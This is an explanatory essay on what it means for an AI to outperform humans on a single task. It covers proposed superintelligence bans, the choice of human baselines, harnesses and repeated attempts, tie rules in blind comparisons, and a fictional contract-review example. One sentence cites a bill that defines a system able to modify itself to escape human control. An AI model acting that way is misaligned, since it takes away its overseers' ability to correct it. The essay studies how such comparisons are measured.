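# What counts as an AI outperforming humans on a single task

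## What it means to compare an AI with humans on one task

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that surpasses people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most definitions of it rest on a comparison in which someone measures what the AI can do and what people can do, and finds the AI ahead. The details of that comparison used to matter little, since philosophers and forecasters were the main users of the term. But in 2025 and 2026, campaigners and legislators began to ask for laws against such systems, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

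A law needs a test that a company and a court can both apply with the same result. The available definitions refer to "most domains" or "essentially all" tasks, so applying any of them would require many findings about single tasks. Before counting the tasks on which an AI outperforms humans, we need to define what outperforming means on one task.

### How the proposals word the comparison

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context below it says that many leading AI companies aim to build a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That phrase describes an ambition, so it would be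 unfair to treat it as a failed legal threshold. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) for a moratorium on new AI data centres reproduces the call, crediting it to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders, but omits the context paragraph. Anyone who wanted to turn the call into law would therefore have to find a definition elsewhere.

An older definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) tentatively described an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in practically every field anyone cares about. A variant on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes intellectual performance that "vastly exceeds that of any human". Both require a large margin, but Bostrom compares the intellect with humans in general, while the variant compares it with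 every individual, including the most gifted person in each field.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have offered the definition most directly intended to become law, and they have worded it in several ways. On 3 September 2026 they announced a forthcoming Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. The ban would cover an AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of domains or tasks, and also one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. Early reports had only these descriptions because the full text was not yet out, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban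 on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.

On 23 September the two sponsors introduced the bill and published its text, which is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Their press release from that day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, no longer contains the word "match" and refers instead to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Common Dreams quoted that sentence. The Associated Press, which reported the bill first, wrote of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The paraphrase in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is much the same. Press accounts that seem to disagree are therefore mostly based on different documents, issued three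 weeks apart. The later wording accompanied the published text and is probably the better guide to it, but neither press release has legal force. A court would use the definition in S. 5493.

Because the sponsors' first definition of superintelligence includes the word "match", the ban would begin about where most people would place artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a less demanding goal. METR's *AGI*, a primer by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical AI able to "match or exceed" what people can do on the great majority of cognitive tasks, which is nearly the sponsors' definition of superintelligence. Roll Call reporter Allison Mollenkamp explained that, in ordinary usage, AGI could equal human reasoning and superintelligence surpasses even AGI. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses "match or exceed", according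 to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, but it adds that the system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods and potentially to modify itself so as to escape human control.

(The Sanders–Casar definition has a second branch, for systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. It depends on an outcome and needs no comparison with anyone.)

### Six choices behind any verdict

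Turning any of these phrases into a test for a single task requires six choices, each of which can change the verdict even if the AI and the people stay the same.

Comparing an AI with humans starts with defining the *task*, a piece of work with stated inputs, working conditions and a way of judging the result. Checking a given pile of contracts for one forbidden clause is a task, because two observers could agree on what the inputs were and whether each answer was right. "Legal work" is too vague to qualify. However, a narrow task may leave out part of the job. For example, a good lawyer checking a contract for one clause will sometimes notice that the whole deal is a bad idea, which this task doesn't measure.

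The next part of the comparison is the *score*, the number that the task's marking rule assigns to a result. For the contracts, the obvious rule is to score each checker by the share it judged correctly. That rule counts a false alarm and a missed clause as equal mistakes, though few clients would consider them equal. A rule that counted only missed clauses might rank the same checkers in a different order.

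Someone must then decide which people to measure. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Read literally, "all humans" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* means that the AI must beat the best person alive, whom nobody can identify for most tasks. "Human cognitive performance", in the wordings of Sanders and Casar, might mean that of the average adult or the average specialist, who would perform very differently on contract law. Some frameworks instead specify a percentage of skilled people that the AI must outperform. The highest of the Google DeepMind levels that METR describes requires an AI to outperform 100% of them.

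Besides the choice of people, the comparison depends on working conditions. Lawyers may work with or without a search function, alone or with a colleague to consult. For an AI, much depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and on the number of *runs*, or attempts at the task. If the examiner keeps only the best of ten runs, the AI's score will tend to rise without any change in the model. The clause about systems that "can easily be modified" makes the comparison harder still, because it would include performance that the AI has not shown yet. A regulator would have to decide how much improvement in the harness counts as easy.

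The comparison also needs a measure, meaning the aspect of performance being compared. This is usually the average score, but it can also be how consistently the AI and the humans succeed, how bad their worst errors are, how fast they work or what they cost. Not all of these clearly count as "cognitive performance". For example, the EA Forum page lists speed superintelligence as a form of superintelligence alongside quality and collective superintelligence, so on that view a system that did nothing better than a person but did everything much faster could qualify. A reader of the Sanders–Casar bill, however, might reasonably think that "exceeds" refers to the quality of the work.

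The last choice is how far ahead the AI must be. The *lead* is how far its performance lies above the human baseline, in a stated unit, and the *required margin* is the smallest lead that a rule counts as outperforming. Among the published wordings, "match" implies a required margin of zero and "exceeds" implies anything above zero. "Significantly", "greatly" and "vastly" each imply a larger margin that nobody has specified. "Significantly" is also ambiguous because in statistics it refers to the evidence that a difference is not due to chance, not to the size of the difference.

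A dispute over the same bill shows the problem with using an adverb without a figure. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, among them the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, compared this wording with an estimate by METR. METR had found that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from the use of AI in research. Schlangen thought it debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly". He objected more strongly to "automate", which has no adverb to dispute and which the sponsors themselves had applied to today's models. Reason reported that the bill's criminal penalties,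 which Sanders and Casar put at up to 20 years in prison, also cover reckless violations. It is hard to see how a developer could judge the risk of crossing a threshold that no one has defined.

Some drafters do make part of the choice. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill on military AI would require evidence that AI error rates do not exceed documented human error rates before officials may use certain waivers, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. The measure is the error rate, the AI need only match humans, and the human figure comes from an existing record. As summarized there, the rule does not specify whose errors the record should cover, how those people were working at the time, or whether a trivial error counts the same as a disastrous one. But it is much closer to a test than "exceeds human cognitive performance", surely in part because its purpose is narrow.

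### The contract example

An invented case makes the choices easier to see. All its figures are fictional, and they describe no real lawyers and no real product.

Suppose the task is to check 1,000 contracts for a forbidden clause. Twenty lawyers each check all the contracts, and an AI does the same several times. The score is the percentage of contracts judged correctly. An ordinary error might send a harmless contract back for an unnecessary second reading. A *severe failure* is an error that does far more harm, such as clearing a contract in which the clause exposes the client to a ruinous claim. The score counts a severe failure the same as any other error.

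| | Twenty lawyers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 96% |
| Standard deviation of the lawyers' scores | 3 points | – |
| Best lawyer's score | 95% | – |
| Time per contract | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per contract | $60 | $0.50 |
| Severe failures, as a share of all contracts | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The standard deviation measures how far the lawyers' scores typically are from their average. Here it is 3 points, so most of the lawyers scored within a few points of 90%.

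Over the whole pile, the average lawyer makes 100 errors, the best lawyer makes 50, and the AI makes 40. The lawyer takes 500 hours and costs $60,000, while the AI takes less than 17 hours and costs $500. But the AI has five severe failures, compared with two for the average lawyer.

If the published phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" refers to the average score of practising lawyers, the AI exceeds it by six points, which seems to settle the question. If the comparison is with "all humans", the AI leads the best lawyer by only one point, and someone has to decide whether that is "significantly" more. A lawyer who wasn't tested might also score 97%. Under a rule like the one in the Slotkin bill, the AI would pass easily if the official counted all errors, 4% against 10%, but fail if the official counted only severe ones.

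The lawyers' client, who pays the bill and bears the losses, might care more about the cost than the six points, or only about the five contracts that went badly wrong. These people can disagree about whether the AI outperforms the lawyers without any of them making an arithmetic mistake, because they care about different figures in the same table. A law that forbids AI from outperforming humans would have to specify which figures count.

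## Choosing the human baseline and the AI's working conditions

The 90% in the contract table applies to twenty particular lawyers who had half an hour per contract. Different lawyers, or an hour per contract, would change that figure and therefore the AI's lead.

Published comparisons often omit details about the human baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, note that developers sometimes claim a model is "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Under their checklist, developers should report who the people were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what was done to get them to perform well. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for grading AI benchmarks, also covers whether the human group was average or expert.

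### Which people to sample

The choice of people can by itself decide whether an AI counts as outperforming humans. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026), OpenAI's researchers compared a model with children aged nine to twelve on basic maths problems about five years ago. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, and the researchers were elated. They had also written that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, which would put the model 45 points behind such a student.

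A general standard needs a comparison group that stays the same as models improve. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI with human cognition, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want a broad sample, but they also want to test abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. The people and the AI do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The researchers then calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. They do this for ten broad faculties, such as memory and reasoning, but the same calculation works for one task.

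That sample would be a poor choice for the contracts, because most adults with a high-school education have never checked a contract for a living. An AI could outperform nearly all of them and still be worse than the lawyer a client would otherwise hire. A legislator worried about jobs would want to know how the AI compares with a typical lawyer, while one worried about whether people could still catch the AI's mistakes would care more about the best specialists. Where the people come from matters too. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to say which human population they are using, because psychologists have relied too heavily on educated participants from rich Western countries.

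Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, *Levels of AGI*, used skilled people instead. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, who presented it in 2023, ranked systems by the share of skilled adults they could match: "Competent" at 50%, "Expert" at 90%, "Virtuoso" at 99% and "Superhuman" at 100%. The level below these, "Emerging", was for a system about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

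These levels translate into contract scores if the lawyers' results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The 50th percentile is then 90%, the 90th is 93.8% and the 99th is 97.0%. At 96%, the AI would be an Expert but not quite a Virtuoso, at about the 98th percentile of lawyers. The raw results of twenty lawyers could not place the AI this precisely, because each lawyer accounts for five percentage points and the AI beat them all.

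### The best of how many?

Neither "superhuman" nor "all humans" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a fixed score to beat, because the best score in a group depends on the size of the group. The best of a thousand lawyers will nearly always beat the best of twenty, even if both groups have the same average.

The bell curve allows us to calculate how much difference this makes. The best of *n* people has a given score when one of them gets that score and the other *n* − 1 all do worse. Averaging over every possible score gives the expected best, in standard deviations above the mean:

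E(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at *z* standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(z) is the share of people who score below that point. The integral runs over all values of *z*.

| Lawyers tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score | The AI's 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 95.6% | 0.4 points ahead |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99.7% | 3.7 points behind |
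| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 104.6% | no meaningful comparison |

The best of the twenty lawyers in the example scored 95%, close to what the formula predicts. The AI therefore beats "the best lawyer" mainly because the examiner tested only twenty. With 28 lawyers, the expected best score would be slightly above 96%, and among a thousand we would expect about 23 to beat the AI.

The figure for a million lawyers is impossible, since nobody can judge more than 100% of the contracts correctly. The normal curve has no upper limit, and a perfect score is only 3.3 standard deviations above the lawyers' average, so the curve puts about one lawyer in 2,300 above 100%. Real scores would bunch up below 100%. The 99.7% for a thousand lawyers, three errors short of perfect, isn't very reliable either. But testing more people can never lower the best score, whatever the distribution of scores.

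In Burnell and colleagues' framework, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. They mention in a footnote that a somewhat stronger test would require it to reach the sample's maximum, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. In the contract example, the average score would vary between groups of twenty lawyers with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, while the best score would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6. There is a 37% chance that at least one lawyer in a new group of twenty would score above 96% and reverse the verdict. The top lawyer was also probably a little lucky, and would be likely to score about half a point lower on a second pile.

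This makes a percentile a better target for a law than a maximum. Testing more lawyers makes an estimate of the 99th percentile more precise without systematically raising it, whereas the maximum can only rise or stay the same. The drawback is that the law would count an AI as outperforming humans while one lawyer in a hundred could still beat it, and anyone who takes "all humans" literally would object.

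An AI that beats the best person overall may still lose to weaker people on some parts of the task. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should make of a chess program that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Similarly, the contract AI could outscore the best lawyer across all the contracts and still do worse than a trainee on the leases.

### Teams and organisations

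Some definitions compare the AI with a group. In "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks "at or above top human expert level". He points out that no single person could do this, since it would take a large collection of top experts. He defines superintelligence as outperforming "collective human expertise" in quality, speed or some other respect. On a single task, then, his AGI need only match a top expert, while his superintelligence must beat what experts can do together.

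In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human and reserve "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The AI must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They chose this bar partly to avoid having to distinguish an individual AI from a collective, since one system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

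No regulator could run that test, and on many tasks it would be pointless, since ten thousand lawyers have no obvious way to spend ten years on a contract that takes half an hour to read. But an AI that outperforms every lawyer in the sample may still lose to a majority vote of three ordinary ones. Suppose three lawyers, each correct 90% of the time, check every contract separately and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the panel is correct when all three are right (72.9% of contracts) or exactly two are (24.3%), for a total of 97.2%, which beats the AI. In practice, a clause that misleads one lawyer will often mislead another, so the gain would be smaller. The AI could also take a majority vote over three runs, though runs of the same model probably share even more of their mistakes.

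### Pay, time and tools in the FrontierMath competition

Evaluators must also decide how to motivate the human participants, how much time to give them and what they may use. The twenty lawyers each need 500 hours to review the contracts, more than twelve working weeks, and a lawyer paid a flat fee may well read the last hundred less carefully than the first hundred. An accuracy bonus might raise the baseline, as might practice on contracts with known answers.

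Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, held a competition at MIT in March 2025 to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the rules. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams of four or five people. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

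Epoch AI also chose questions to suit the people, and acknowledged that this favoured them. Seven were general questions that a bright undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were advanced ones in four fields that matched the specialists' backgrounds. Epoch AI wanted to test mathematical reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, where it thought AI was already far ahead of any one mathematician.

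OpenAI's o4-mini-medium answered five questions correctly, or 22%, in a single attempt. That put it less than one question ahead of the average team, which scored 19%, but behind the strongest teams, which solved about 26%. If a question counts as solved when at least one of the eight teams got it right, the humans scored 35%. The AI solved no question that every team had missed.

Epoch AI considered the average team score too low, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and the combined score too generous, because it gave the humans about eight attempts to the AI's one. It estimated human performance on these questions at 20–30%, a range that includes the AI's score. It also tried to adjust the human scores for the full benchmark, which had a smaller share of the hardest problems, and got 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. But Epoch AI doubted this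 method, because the same adjustment gave about 37% for the AI, which had scored only 19% on the full benchmark.

More time might also have changed the result. The AI took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought that people might improve substantially with more time, and that AI performance tends to level off sooner. Although the competition was a fairly careful attempt at a human baseline, its results supported opposite verdicts.

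AI scores have since far exceeded these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate set of exceptionally difficult FrontierMath problems, and describes the tier as saturated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the other 41. The score calls for some caution because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the launch charts that the blogger thezvi lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include FrontierMath.

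The 2025 competition can't provide the human baseline for this newer comparison. Its questions came from the three easier tiers of a version of the benchmark that Epoch AI replaced in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of all the problems. It seems very likely that GPT-6 Astra would beat all eight teams, but subtracting 19% or 35% from 97.6% wouldn't give its lead, because the human and AI scores come from different sets of questions.

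### The AI's harness and attempts

The AI also has working conditions, and its developer usually chooses them. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and because the bare model would behave differently from the product people use. They acknowledge that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

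A regulator who tested only the harness a company sells could therefore miss systems covered by the Sanders–Casar clause on easy modification. A model may also score low because its safeguards made it refuse some of the work, not because it lacked the ability, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safety measures were active during the test.

Giving both sides the same tools doesn't always produce a fair test. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which would measure an AI's ability to search if it could use the internet. They conclude that the people should at least have access to the same tools as the AI. Burden, however, warns that a test that is valid for one kind of subject may not be valid for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. If the contracts were poor scans,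 an AI that couldn't process images would fail for a reason unrelated to law, while the lawyers would be barely affected.

An AI's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, and eight, or 17%, across both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites evidence that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs. If that held without limit, enough runs would eventually solve everything. To check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and concluded that a good part of it was still out of reach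 in October 2025.

Whether extra attempts should count depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, and someone trying to break into a computer knows when they are in, so a system that succeeds once in four attempts may be nearly as useful to them as one that always succeeds. The client with 1,000 contracts has no answer key. If one run clears a contract and another flags it, somebody still has to find out which is right. A score that credits the AI whenever any run was correct would therefore overstate how useful it is to the client. The combined score of the eight FrontierMath teams has the same weakness, because the teams had no way of knowing which of their answers to submit.

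### Whether the people may use AI

Epoch AI's rule against generative AI made sense for a comparison between people and AI, but people increasingly work with AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure teams of humans and AI, though they would keep tests of AI alone for basic screening. They cite a study in which people working with AI assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than people or AI did alone. They also cite research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust, so the combination isn't always better.

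This choice can affect when a law applies. If the lawyers may use the same AI, they can adopt its answers whenever they have nothing to add, so the AI alone will rarely outperform them by much. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and decide against it, partly because it could set the bar far higher than their own definition does. A ban that used this test might not apply until long after AI had outperformed every unaided expert.

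If the human baseline excludes AI, it must also specify which other technology people may use. Genewein and colleagues remark that human performance changes over time, because better tools and education make people more capable. At the extreme, people could claim to match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the paper limits its imagined experts to the technology and knowledge available in 2010.

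A legislator could copy the idea and fix a date, so that the threshold wouldn't rise every time the lawyers got better software. But a baseline measured once can become unreliable, because the contracts and their answers might leak into an AI's training data. This is why Burnell and colleagues want private tasks that systems have not seen. If they did leak, the regulator would need new contracts and a new group of lawyers to check them using only the tools of the chosen year.

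## Average scores and head-to-head judgements

Most claims that an AI outperforms people compare two average scores. An examiner gives both sides the same items (questions, contracts or other pieces of work), marks each result and divides each side's total by the number of items. In the contract example, the lawyers averaged 90% and the AI 96%, so the AI leads by six percentage points.

Professional work often has no single right answer, so examiners may mark it with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a set of 1,100 questions about law and finance, experts wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question and gave each a weight between −10 and +10, so that harmful advice loses points. Scale AI then turns the weighted total into a score from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0 as 0, so seriously harmful advice can get the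 same score as a blank answer.

### What goes into the average

Burden treats the average as the result we should expect on an item drawn at random from some distribution. If the items fall into a few kinds, that comes to

average = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of items of the first kind, s₁ is the success rate on that kind, and so on. Whoever picks the items also picks the shares, whether or not they mean to.

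Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 contracts follow a standard template and 200 are unusual. The figures below are also fictional, but they are consistent with the overall scores of 90% and 96%.

| | Standard contracts | Unusual contracts | Average, 800 standard and 200 unusual | Average, 200 standard and 800 unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 91% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| AI | 99% | 84% | 96% | 87% |

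Reversing the proportions removes the AI's lead, and a still larger share of unusual contracts would put the lawyers ahead, even though neither side's skill at checking contracts has changed.

Adding items that everyone gets right also shrinks the lead. If the examiner added 9,000 easy contracts that the AI and every lawyer judged correctly, the AI would score 99.6% and the lawyers 99%. The lead would shrink from 6 points to 0.6, although the AI would still make 40 errors and the average lawyer 100. If a law stated its threshold in points, a developer who wanted to stay below it would have a reason to ask for many easy contracts.

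The AI and the humans should therefore answer the same items, or at least large random samples from the same pool. If the lawyers checked only the 200 unusual contracts while the AI checked all 1,000, the AI would appear to lead by ten points, but four of those points would come from the difference between the two sets of contracts.

Even a fair average applies only to items like the ones in the test. Burden discusses a test of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) that contained only film reviews. He imagines a program that identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. The program might score quite well without being able to judge the tone of a text, but it would be useless on other texts, such as letters of complaint.

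### Blind comparison by experts

A good report or slide deck can take many forms, so no answer key could list them all. Examiners can instead ask experts to compare the AI's work with a person's, without telling them which is which, and count how often they prefer the AI's.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to office work for OpenAI. The researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and an average of 14, based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The tasks would take an expert about seven hours on average and can involve spreadsheets, design files or audio.

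For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of them, which the paper describes as "just over half the tasks" although it is slightly under half. The result is from 2025, and current models would very probably do better. OpenAI did not include GDPval in its benchmark tables for GPT-6 Astra.

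The 47.6% includes ties, so a rate of 50% on this measure does not mean that the two sides are equal. If two equally good workers tie on a tenth of their tasks and split the rest evenly, each will "win or tie" 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so the human experts won at least 4.8 percentage points more often than it did, and each percentage point of ties adds another point to that gap.

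On the contracts, where ties would be very common, the choice could decide the verdict. Count a contract as a win for the AI if it judges correctly and the lawyer doesn't, and as a tie if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the AI wins 9.6% of the contracts against an average lawyer, loses 3.6% and ties the other 86.8%. These figures support several win rates:

| How the examiner treats ties | The AI's win rate |
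|---|---|
| Ties count as losses | 9.6% |
| Ties count as half a win | 53.0% |
| Ties don't count at all | 72.7% |
| Ties count as wins | 96.4% |

By the last rule, the lawyer also has a high win rate, 90.4%. A law that uses the phrase "match or exceed" could reasonably count ties in the AI's favour, but one that uses "exceeds" should not. Either law would need to state its rule for ties, because people who read that "the AI won or tied 96% of comparisons" will tend to remember "won".

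Pairs of experts in GDPval reached the same verdict on 71% of comparisons, which limits how high a win rate can go. A rough calculation can ignore ties and assume that each comparison has a true winner, which each expert independently identifies with the same probability. Experts who agree 71% of the time must then be right about 82% of the time. An AI that was truly better on every task would therefore win only about 82% of its comparisons. If a law required a win rate of 90%, no AI could reach it with judges like these.

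The experts probably disagree partly because they value different things. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert who cares about appearance would rank the two differently from one who cares about accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because the models' habits could give them away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

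A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner was. To find out, the researchers took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked more experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. About 29% of ratings called it bad or catastrophic. Another 23% preferred the AI's work, roughly what we would expect from experts who agree 71% of the time.

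Since experts are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use AI models as judges. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, and they still recommend human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks throughout its main analysis. In a consistency check, three judge models agreed with each other on 72.3–77.2% of comparisons. That is about as often as the human experts agreed, but it isn't evidence that the models would agree with the experts, since the models may share the same biases. Scale AI compared its judge with people and found 80.2% agreement, against 79.6% between two human experts. Its judge had an easier task, though, because it checked answers against one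 criterion at a time.

The mix of tasks affects a win rate just as it affects an average. Models in GDPval did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. The strongest models were close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some context from the requests, such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. The standard test therefore overstates how well an AI would do for users who give vaguer instructions.

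Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake when tracking the progress of the best models. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. We can't subtract that from GDPval's 47.6%, which is a win rate against people. But a reader who saw only the 12% would get a very different impression of how well AI does professional work from one who saw only the 47.6%.

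### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

On some tasks, every item has a right answer but nobody knows for certain what it is. Evaluators usually ask several people to label each item and treat the majority's label as correct. An AI can never beat the majority on such a test, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a method that can still show that an AI is more accurate than the average labeller.

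They begin by working out the highest accuracy the people could have, given how often they agree. Suppose that two lawyers are each right on 90% of the contracts and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of the contracts and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Someone who knew only the 82% could work backwards. If each lawyer is right with probability p, they are both right at least p² of the time, and they agree at least as often as they are both right. So p² can't be more than 82%, and p can't be more than its square root, 90.6%. With more people, the calculation uses the average agreement over all pairs:

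average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

This assumes that one person being right about an item doesn't make another person less likely to be right about it. That is normally plausible, because an easy item is easy for everyone. It could fail if one lawyer understood only leases and the other only loans. The bound still holds when people make the same mistakes, but it is looser. If the lawyers kept misreading the same clauses and therefore agreed on 93% of the contracts, the bound would rise to 96.4%, and an AI known to be right 96% of the time would no longer exceed it.

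Xu and colleagues use the share of items on which the AI agrees with the pooled human label as the lowest accuracy it could have. This share counts the AI as right when it repeats a mistake in the pooled label, and as wrong when it corrects one. Xu and colleagues assume that when the pooled label is wrong, the AI is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. It then corrects at least as many mistakes as it repeats, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pooled label. If this minimum is above the maximum for the people, we can conclude without an answer key that the AI is better than the average labeller.

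Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on two artificial tasks with known answers, in which ten people looked at 100 images and named the most common colour or shape. They then applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On a set of 10,000 items, people's average accuracy could be at most about 88–90%, depending on the version of the bound, while the best AI agreed with the pooled labels on 91.9%. The method gave more than 99.9% confidence that the AI was better. The AI also came out ahead on a smaller test of whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative, but with only about 62% confidence. When the same kind of test had five categories instead of two, no model exceeded the bound.

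The assumption about the AI is the weaker of the two, because many models learn from human labels and may learn the humans' mistakes too. Suppose that nobody had the answers to the 1,000 contracts, and that the lawyers' majority was wrong on 30 of them because of a common misreading. An AI trained on the lawyers' old files might repeat 25 of those mistakes and avoid only 5. If it agreed with the majority on 980 contracts, the method would put its accuracy at 98% or higher, when it was right on only 960, or 96%. Xu and colleagues warn that their assumptions may not hold on every task, and advise users to check them against a small set of reliable answers where possible. For contracts, that might mean paying a few senior specialists to settle perhaps a hundred of them. The method also shows only that the AI beats the average labeller, which is a much weaker claim than beating all humans.

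### The 2023 audit of "superhuman" scores

Researchers at the time called many models superhuman, including those that Xu and colleagues tested. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined such claims about natural language understanding (NLU) in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). They looked mainly at SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the SuperGLUE tasks.

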